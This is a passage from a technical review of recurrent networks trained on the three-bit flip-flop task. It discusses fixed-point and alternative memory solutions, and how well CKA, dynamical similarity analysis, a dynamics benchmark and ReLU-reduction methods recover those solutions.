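At $h = 1$, a positive pulse adds 0 and a negative pulse adds −2, which takes the state to −1. At $h = -1$, a negative pulse adds 0 and a positive pulse adds 2, which takes the state to 1. Without a pulse, every value of $h$ is a marginally stable fixed point. The pulse therefore has to move the state all the way to its new value, whereas in the canonical solution it only has to push the state across a boundary, and the network's own dynamics complete the flip.

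The jointly trained GRU responded to pulses in much the same way. At each memory state, three of the six possible pulses flip a bit and three repeat a stored value. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of each pulse along the slow directions and found it was essentially zero for pulses that repeated a stored value.

This mechanism needs separate inputs for positive and negative pulses, which the experiment provided. If each channel had a single input of +1 or −1, the two pulses would have exactly opposite effects in a linear approximation, so neither could have an effect while the other had none.

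The training trials also did not require the network to store bits for long. They lasted 25 steps, and each channel received a pulse in two thirds of them. On longer trials, marginal stability could be a disadvantage, because nothing corrects small errors along the slow directions. An eigenvalue of 1.025 would even enlarge a small displacement about twelvefold over 100 steps without a pulse. The jointly trained solution is therefore good evidence that the task, as scored, can be solved in another way, but not that this solution would store bits as reliably as stable fixed points do.

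### Memory states that oscillate

The alternatives so far all came from special procedures, but ordinary training can also produce memory states that are not fixed points. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, studied a one-bit flip-flop with separate "set" and "reset" inputs. A pulse on the set input drives the output high, and a pulse on the reset input drives it low. Jarne trained networks of 50 tanh units, more than 20 starting from random normal weights and more than 20 from random orthogonal matrices, without penalising any type of solution.

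In some trained networks the low state was a fixed point, while in others the units kept oscillating even though the output remained low. A readout can cancel such an oscillation completely. For example, if three units oscillate with equal amplitude a third of a cycle apart and the readout weights them equally, their contributions always add up to zero.

Jarne linked the two behaviours to the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix. Before training, these lie inside or on the unit circle, and training moves a few of them outside it. A real eigenvalue greater than 1 usually goes with steady activity, and a complex pair outside the circle usually goes with an oscillation. Most of the flip-flop networks had one real eigenvalue and one complex pair outside the circle, and the pair was generally associated with the low output.

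The angle of the eigenvalue pair in the complex plane approximately predicts the oscillation's frequency. At 36 degrees, for instance, one cycle takes about ten steps. The prediction is approximate because these eigenvalues describe the network near zero activity, while a sustained oscillation is large enough to reach the flatter parts of tanh.

This solution is less suited to the three-bit task. An oscillation centred on zero gives a zero output, which suits a low state, but every output in the three-bit task must stay at +1 or −1. The activity therefore also needs a steady component. The units could still oscillate around that component, but the oscillation alone could not represent the memory. In preliminary work on the three-bit task, Jarne found eight fixed points, and suggests that simpler tasks constrain training less.

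### How much trained networks vary

Other evidence supports the idea that variety depends on the task. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from the state $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in ten time units. Some networks placed a stable fixed point near the target. In others, the state circled near the target, or passed through it and then decayed towards zero. The objective scored only the state at time ten, so it did not distinguish between these solutions.

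The researchers also trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, a network had to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Networks trained with identical settings stored the first pulse in different ways, some at slow points and others in cycles. The cycles affected the output only when they tested the networks with larger pulses and longer delays than in training.

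None of these tasks is a flip-flop, so the study does not contradict the 2019 survey. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. Unexpected inputs also matter for the flip-flop, where HNC produced networks that looked alike on ordinary trials but differed when the pulses changed.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, the survey of 3,400 networks on four tasks, included the flip-flop. According to Huang and colleagues, harder tasks and larger networks both led to less variation between the trained networks in the survey. In their own experiments with image classifiers, larger networks had a larger share of flat directions. Larger networks may therefore have more alternative solutions nearby, even though training reaches fewer of them.

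Flip-flop networks also differ in which connections matter. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports tests on three trained networks of 64 tanh units. The study uses the Schur decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a set of activity patterns and the couplings between them. Some couplings could be deleted with little loss, but which ones varied between the trained networks. This variation does not rule out a shared arrangement of fixed points.

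Researchers do not yet agree on why trained networks solve the three-bit flip-flop task in relatively similar ways. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found more diverse solutions to a modular arithmetic task, and calls the reason for this difference an open question.

### Does the task or the training determine the solution?

One explanation is that the task itself leads to the canonical solution. The outputs must hold any of eight combinations of values for an unpredictable time, and eight stable fixed points are a simple way to do this. The solution also changes when the task does, as Kim and colleagues showed by varying the size of the pulses.

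The weaknesses of the HNC networks also support this explanation. If the real task is to hold each bit until the next pulse, however long that takes and despite small disturbances, then a network that loses its memory during a long gap between pulses has not solved it. On that view, the alternative networks pass only because the test doesn't fully check for this ability.

The other explanation is that many solutions exist and ordinary training selects one. Qian and Pehlevan attribute the selection to a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to settle on a minimal set of fixed points and other simple structures. Huang and colleagues likewise cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent favours solutions with small, low-rank weights. The undirected walks are especially relevant because they followed random flat directions and did not aim to remove fixed points. The GRU comparison also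 supports this explanation, since only the training objective changed while the architecture and task stayed the same.

The architectures that Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared could agree because of the task or because gradient descent biased them all in the same way. The FORCE and ridge-regression networks do not show which explanation is right either, because they have output feedback.

The alternative networks rule out the strongest version of the first explanation, which holds that any network that performs well on ordinary trials must have eight stable fixed points. They do not show how common other solutions are. A large share of flat directions around one network does not measure how many low-error networks lack fixed points, and the walks allowed much more error than the original training did.

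Even if the task required a network to store its bits permanently and recover from small disturbances, stable fixed points would not be necessary, since the two-unit example with $k = 2$ does both without one. The tendency of trained networks to use fixed points must therefore come from something other than the task, most plausibly from training.

Researchers could test how much of the remaining freedom comes from undemanding trials by repeating the undirected walks while matching the anchor's outputs on long silences, noisy hidden states and pulses of different sizes. If the eight fixed points still disappeared, the weaknesses in the current alternatives would not explain why those networks can do without them. If the points survived in most walks, the need for reliable memory would explain more of the canonical solution than current evidence suggests.

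## The task as a test for methods of analysis

Researchers also use the three-bit flip-flop task to test methods for analysing networks, because they expect to know in advance what a correct analysis will find. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) chose it as one of three test tasks in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* because its inputs and dynamics are simple and earlier research describes it well. They expect a trained network to have stable fixed points at the corners of a cube and unstable ones along the edges. This arrangement is easy to distinguish from a line attractor (a continuous line of fixed points) or an oscillation.

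However, the expected answer may be wrong for any particular network. Direct training gave Tamura and Tanaka's six-ReLU networks the right eight stable points only 29% of the time, and Huang and colleagues removed all eight from an accurate network. The test is therefore sound only if someone checks the fixed points of every network. If a method identifies one of ten flip-flop networks as working differently from the rest, we can't tell whether the result is correct unless someone has searched that network for fixed points.

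The eight memory states are easy to check by running the network with zero input, but a search can miss some of the saddles.

### Comparing the shape of the activity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representational geometry of two networks in four steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states at the same moments.
2. Subtract each unit's average activity.
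3. For each network, make a table of the dot products between every pair of recorded states.
4. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them.

If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' centred states, the result is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two tables are proportional, and Huang and colleagues' distance is $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$.

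Shuffling the recorded moments in the same way for both networks would not change their CKA score, so CKA does not measure how one state leads to the next.

Two one-bit units from earlier examples show the consequence. The first, $x_t = \tanh(3x_{t-1} + 6u_t)$, has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The second, $h_t = (1 - u_t^2)\,h_{t-1} + u_t$, has a continuous line of fixed points and does not correct errors. Both units flip in a single step and then stay within 0.005 of $+1$ or $-1$, so their CKA on the same inputs is almost exactly 1. The units would be hard to distinguish by any method that uses only this undisturbed activity. Their difference becomes obvious only when noise or another disturbance moves the state away from $\pm 1$.

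### Comparing the dynamics

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how activity changes over time. The method has five steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their activity at equal time intervals.
2. Join each state to a number of earlier states to make one long list. This is called a delay embedding.
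3. Apply principal component analysis to these lists, keep the $r$ leading components, and scale them to equal variance.
4. For each network, fit the $r \times r$ matrix $A$ that best predicts the components at the next time step from the present ones.
5. Rotate one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and measure the difference that remains.

The last step calculates

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\,\|A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\|_F,$$

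where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. It appears on both sides of $A_2$ because a rotation of the axes changes both the present state and the predicted one. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version that measures the angle between the matrices, from 0 to $\pi$.

Fitting a linear model to a nonlinear network makes sense because of Koopman theory, which says that a nonlinear system becomes linear when its description includes enough functions of its state. For example, the system

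$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$$

is nonlinear. Adding $y = x_1^2$ as a third variable makes it linear, because $y \to 0.81\,y$ and $x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + y$. An exact description can require infinitely many such functions, so DSA uses past states as a practical substitute.

For the flip-flop experiment, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units, using the four architectures and two activation functions of the 2019 survey. They kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.05. They ran all 240 on the same 64 input sequences, reduced the activity to ten principal components, and fitted models with 75 delays and $r = 100$. For comparison, they applied Procrustes analysis to the activity itself. This method rotates one network's states to fit the other's and measures the remaining mismatch, so, like CKA, it compares geometry.

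The Procrustes distances, which compare geometry, grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and a linear classifier could identify both with high accuracy. Under DSA, the distances were close to zero, the architectures intermingled, and the classifier performed near chance.

Whether this was the right answer depends on the networks' actual fixed points. Ostrow and colleagues call it correct on the basis of the 2019 survey, but they report no fixed-point search of the 240 networks in their main text. Nearly a tenth of the networks in that survey may have had an unusual number of fixed points. If the same proportion did here, that would be more than 20 networks, and DSA should perhaps have separated some of them.

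The experiment also included no flip-flop network known to solve the task differently, so a measure that could not detect any difference would have grouped the 240 networks together just as well.

Part of the agreement may come from the inputs. If a channel receives a pulse of random sign in 5% of time steps, the best linear prediction of its bit's next value is 0.95 times the present value, and older values do not improve it. A linear model fitted to the bit would therefore have an eigenvalue of 0.95, which implies a memory that halves every 13 or 14 steps, even if the network held the bit perfectly. This eigenvalue depends on the pulse rate and is the same for every network that performs the task, whether or not the network has stable fixed points. The fitted matrix also cannot have eight separate fixed points, because a linear map has either one fixed point or a continuous set of them.

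Ostrow and colleagues' other tests show that DSA can detect differences in dynamics under suitable conditions. They simulated 100 noisy networks of each of three kinds: those with two stable fixed points, those with a line attractor, and those with a single stable fixed point. They adjusted the inputs so that the average activity looked the same in all three. A classifier using DSA distances identified the kind of network almost perfectly, but one using Procrustes distances could not. The noise made this possible by repeatedly displacing the state, which exposed how each network responds to small disturbances.

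They also tested a ring attractor, a closed loop of states that a network can hold. When they changed the ring's shape without breaking it, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. In a separate series, they gradually closed an open line into a ring. The distance from the original line stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly $\pi/2$.

Huang and colleagues' undirected walks provide the contrast that the flip-flop experiment lacked. DSA did not detect the loss of the eight fixed points, the structure that the flip-flop test uses as its known answer. A large DSA distance is more informative than a small one, because the walks steered to increase the distance changed the number of fixed points.

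DSA can also give a nonzero distance between networks that share a fixed-point topology. Ostrow and colleagues describe it as measuring how far two systems are from being conjugate, a strict equivalence that requires a continuous, reversible map between them. The systems $x \to 0.9\,x$ and $x \to 0.5\,x$ are conjugate because both simply decay to zero, but their matrices are 0.4 apart by the formula above. Two canonical flip-flop networks that settle at different speeds could have a nonzero DSA distance for the same reason. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy instead.

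### Recovering dynamics from simulated recordings

An experimenter who records from a brain sees the spikes of some of its neurons, but not the dynamics that produced them and usually not all the inputs. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark tests whether a model fitted to such recordings has found the right dynamics:

1. Train a network on a task such as the three-bit flip-flop. This "task-trained" network supplies the true dynamics.
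2. Convert its hidden states into the firing rates of simulated neurons, and generate random spikes at those rates.
3. Train a second, "data-driven" model to reproduce the simulated activity. The model either receives the true inputs or has to infer them.
4. Compare the second model's hidden states and inputs with the true ones.

The benchmark includes the task-trained networks and tools for finding fixed points, so users can check their results against the exact network that generated their data.

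Researchers had often tested data-driven models on chaotic systems. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022), for example, used systems with 3 or 10 state variables to simulate the spikes of 10 or 100 neurons. The equations of such systems are known exactly, but the systems perform no task and typically have no external inputs, whereas a flip-flop network has both. The 2025 version of the benchmark called chaotic systems poor proxies for brain circuits, but the 2026 version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues), treats task-trained networks as a complement to chaotic systems and includes one task with nearly chaotic dynamics.

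Versteeg and colleagues judge a data-driven model by how well it reconstructs activity, whether it has features that the true network lacks, and how accurately it infers the inputs. Failing each of these criteria would affect a flip-flop model differently.

| Failure | Reconstructed activity | Possible effect on the model's fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Misses part of the true activity | Some memory states are missing |
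| Invented features | Can be accurate | There are extra fixed points |
| Misattributed inputs | Can be exact | Memory states are missing because the inferred inputs do their work |

In their example of an invented feature, a one-bit model has an extra dimension. When the bit switches on and then off, the state settles at a different point from where it started. The model gives the correct output but has three resting points for a memory with two values.

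To detect such features, the benchmark tests how well the true hidden states predict the model's. A test in the opposite direction can miss them. Suppose a model has one variable that copies the true state and a second, unrelated variable of equal variance. The model's states predict the true state perfectly, but the true state predicts only half of the variance in the model's states.

The one-unit memory shows why misattributed inputs are difficult to detect. Its equation is

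$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2\tanh(x) + u,$$

where $u$ consists of brief pulses. A data-driven model could use the simpler equation $dx/dt = -x + \hat{u}$ and infer the input $\hat{u} = 2\tanh(x) + u$. Both equations then produce exactly the same activity. But in the second, the inferred input has to stay on at about $\pm 1.915$ between pulses to hold the memory. Without input, that model has only one fixed point, at zero, while the true system has three. No recording of $x$ alone could show which equation is right. Supplying the true pulses removes this ambiguity because the model then has to hold the bit without help between them.

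Reconstruction accuracy therefore cannot identify the models that have recovered the fixed points, and the model with the best score may have the wrong ones. Versteeg and colleagues report earlier findings that even nearly perfect reconstruction does not guarantee accurate dynamics, and that models with invented features often reconstruct activity better than models without them.

A student thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), added comparisons of fixed points and time scales to the benchmark and found a related problem in a task that requires comparing two random streams of clicks. Data-driven models could fit the activity without preserving the time scales of the task-trained networks. Measures based on firing rates were robust across models, but those that compared hidden states were reliable only for models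 with few dimensions.

An error in a time scale can be easy to miss in a short recording. Two memories with eigenvalues of 0.995 and 0.999 retain 95% and 99% of a stored value after ten steps, a difference that random spiking could hide. After 100 steps, they retain 61% and 90%.

### Reducing a network to fewer nonlinear units

Tamura and Tanaka use the flip-flop task to test a method for finding the simplest network with a given set of fixed points. Their almost-linear networks follow the equation

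$$\mathbf{z}_t = A\mathbf{z}_{t-1} + W\phi(\mathbf{z}_{t-1}) + \mathbf{h} + C\mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a constant vector and $C$ contains the input weights. The function $\phi$ applies a ReLU to $P$ of the 20 state variables and leaves the others unchanged. For the three-bit task, the first three state variables are also the outputs.

The number of fixed points sets a lower limit on the number of ReLUs. A linear region holds at most one isolated fixed point, so $Q$ fixed points need at least $Q$ regions. Since $P$ ReLUs create at most $2^P$ regions,

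$$P \ge \lceil \log_2 Q \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Reaching the limit does not guarantee that a suitable network exists or that training will find it. In the three-bit experiments, the smallest successful networks had six ReLUs, one more than the limit for the full grid.

Training small networks directly often fails, so Tamura and Tanaka start with a larger "parent" network and simplify it:

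1. Train a parent with ten ReLUs and calculate its fixed points in all 1,024 possible regions.
2. Run the parent on the task, recording which regions it visits and in what order.
3. Choose one ReLU to make linear. This removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side of it.
4. Reject the choice if it would merge two regions that each contain a fixed point. Otherwise, repeat the process with the remaining ReLUs.
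5. Among the permitted reductions, select those with the fewest regions, then those with the fewest ReLUs.
6. Copy the parent's weights into the reduced network and retrain it, changing the chosen ReLUs to linear units gradually over the first 200 of 2,000 training steps.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose a network with three ReLUs has fixed points in the regions 001, 011 and 111, where 1 means active. Making the first ReLU linear would turn the last two labels into 11 and merge their regions. Making the second linear would merge the first two regions. Making the third linear leaves the labels 00, 01 and 11, which are all different, so only this reduction passes.

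In one three-bit network, the procedure reduced the number of ReLUs from ten to six and the number of visited regions from 141 to 27. These counts describe the parent network's activity with some boundaries removed, not that of a retrained network. The retraining objective combines the task error with two terms that keep the reduced network's states, and the signs of its remaining ReLU variables, close to the parent's.

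This procedure produced the rise from about 29% to 78% in the success rate of three-bit networks with six ReLUs. It also involves more training than the direct method, since the parent receives 3,000 steps before the reduced network receives its 2,000, whereas a directly trained network receives only 3,000. A control experiment shows that extra training does not explain the whole gain. Tamura and Tanaka retrained networks from the same parents after making the same number of ReLUs linear but choosing different ones. Without the terms that match the parent, 97% of the networks from the selected reductions succeeded, compared with 23% of the controls. (These rates count individual runs, while the 78% gives each parent equal weight.)

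Success depended only on the eight stable fixed points. The successful retrained networks matched only about 41% of the grid's saddles, compared with 28% for their parents.

The task does not require the full grid, so the 41% is not necessarily a failure rate. But the rise from 28% means that the reduced networks resemble the ideal grid more than their parents do, so retraining must have changed some of the saddles. A reduced network might therefore be a good minimal solution to the task but a poor explanation of how its parent works. Comparing its saddles with the parent's, instead of with the grid, would test this.

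Retraining without the matching terms produced a higher success rate for three bits, about 85%, and a lower task error. With the matching terms, the successful networks recovered more of the grid, about 58% of all 27 points compared with 49% without them. Since all of these networks had the eight corners, they recovered about 40% and 28% of the other 19 points, respectively. The best method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants reliable memories, accurate outputs or a particular arrangement of saddles.

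### Continuous memories and unknown solutions

A method that succeeds on the flip-flop task may not work on other systems, even when their fixed points are known. Tamura and Tanaka also tested their method on four chaotic systems, three from the Chua family and the Dadras system.

| System | Success with direct training | Success with reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit flip-flop | 48% | 92% |
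| Three-bit flip-flop | 29% | 78% |
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 0% | 15% |

For the chaotic systems, a model succeeded if it had the right number of fixed points and visited the right number of regions. The number of fixed points could be misleading on its own. In the retrained Dadras models, only about 22% of the target fixed points had a counterpart in the right place.

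The lower limit on the number of ReLUs applies only to isolated fixed points, so it does not cover continuous memories. For example, the unit $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$ can hold any value, so it has infinitely many fixed points. Applying the limit would suggest that it needs infinitely many ReLUs, but it needs none because it is linear.

A method that reliably finds eight separate fixed points might still mistake a line attractor for a set of separate memories, because a fixed-point search returns a finite list of points even when they lie on a continuous line. The Jacobian helps to tell the two apart, because at a line attractor one eigenvalue is very close to 1 in discrete time, or to 0 in continuous time. The usual flip-flop task does not test whether a method can make this distinction. Kim and colleagues studied a version with pulses of varying size, which would be a better test because networks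 trained on it develop marginally stable points.

Each network needs the same check even when the task has a standard continuous solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* also trained networks to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on a context signal. The ordinary network had marginally stable fixed points, as a line attractor should. The networks pushed away from this solution during training oscillated instead, and the fixed points examined in them were not marginally stable.

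A test on the flip-flop provides even less assurance when nobody knows the solution in advance. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* used DSA to compare networks because Ostrow and colleagues had shown that it could ignore differences in geometry. The trained networks' solutions varied, and only some used phase codes, which represent numbers by the timing of an oscillation. A small DSA distance between two such networks is weak evidence that they compute in the same way, though a large one is a good reason to examine them separately.

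Researchers can sometimes know how networks should be related without knowing their fixed points. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) uses three simple decision tasks and a fourth that combines their elements. In the fourth, the network must wait through a delay and then report which of two noisy inputs was lower on average. Researchers know from the tasks' design which elements they share, so they can test DSA against a different kind of known answer.

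The flip-flop would be a stronger test if it always included networks that perform equally well but have different fixed points. The canonical networks, Huang and colleagues' drifting network, and Smith and colleagues' jointly trained GRU would make a suitable set once a search had confirmed the fixed points of each. A method for comparing dynamics should group the canonical networks together regardless of architecture and separate them from the other two. Adding noise to the hidden states would help methods that use only recorded activity to distinguish the networks, because two networks that settle into the same states may respond very differently when displaced from them.
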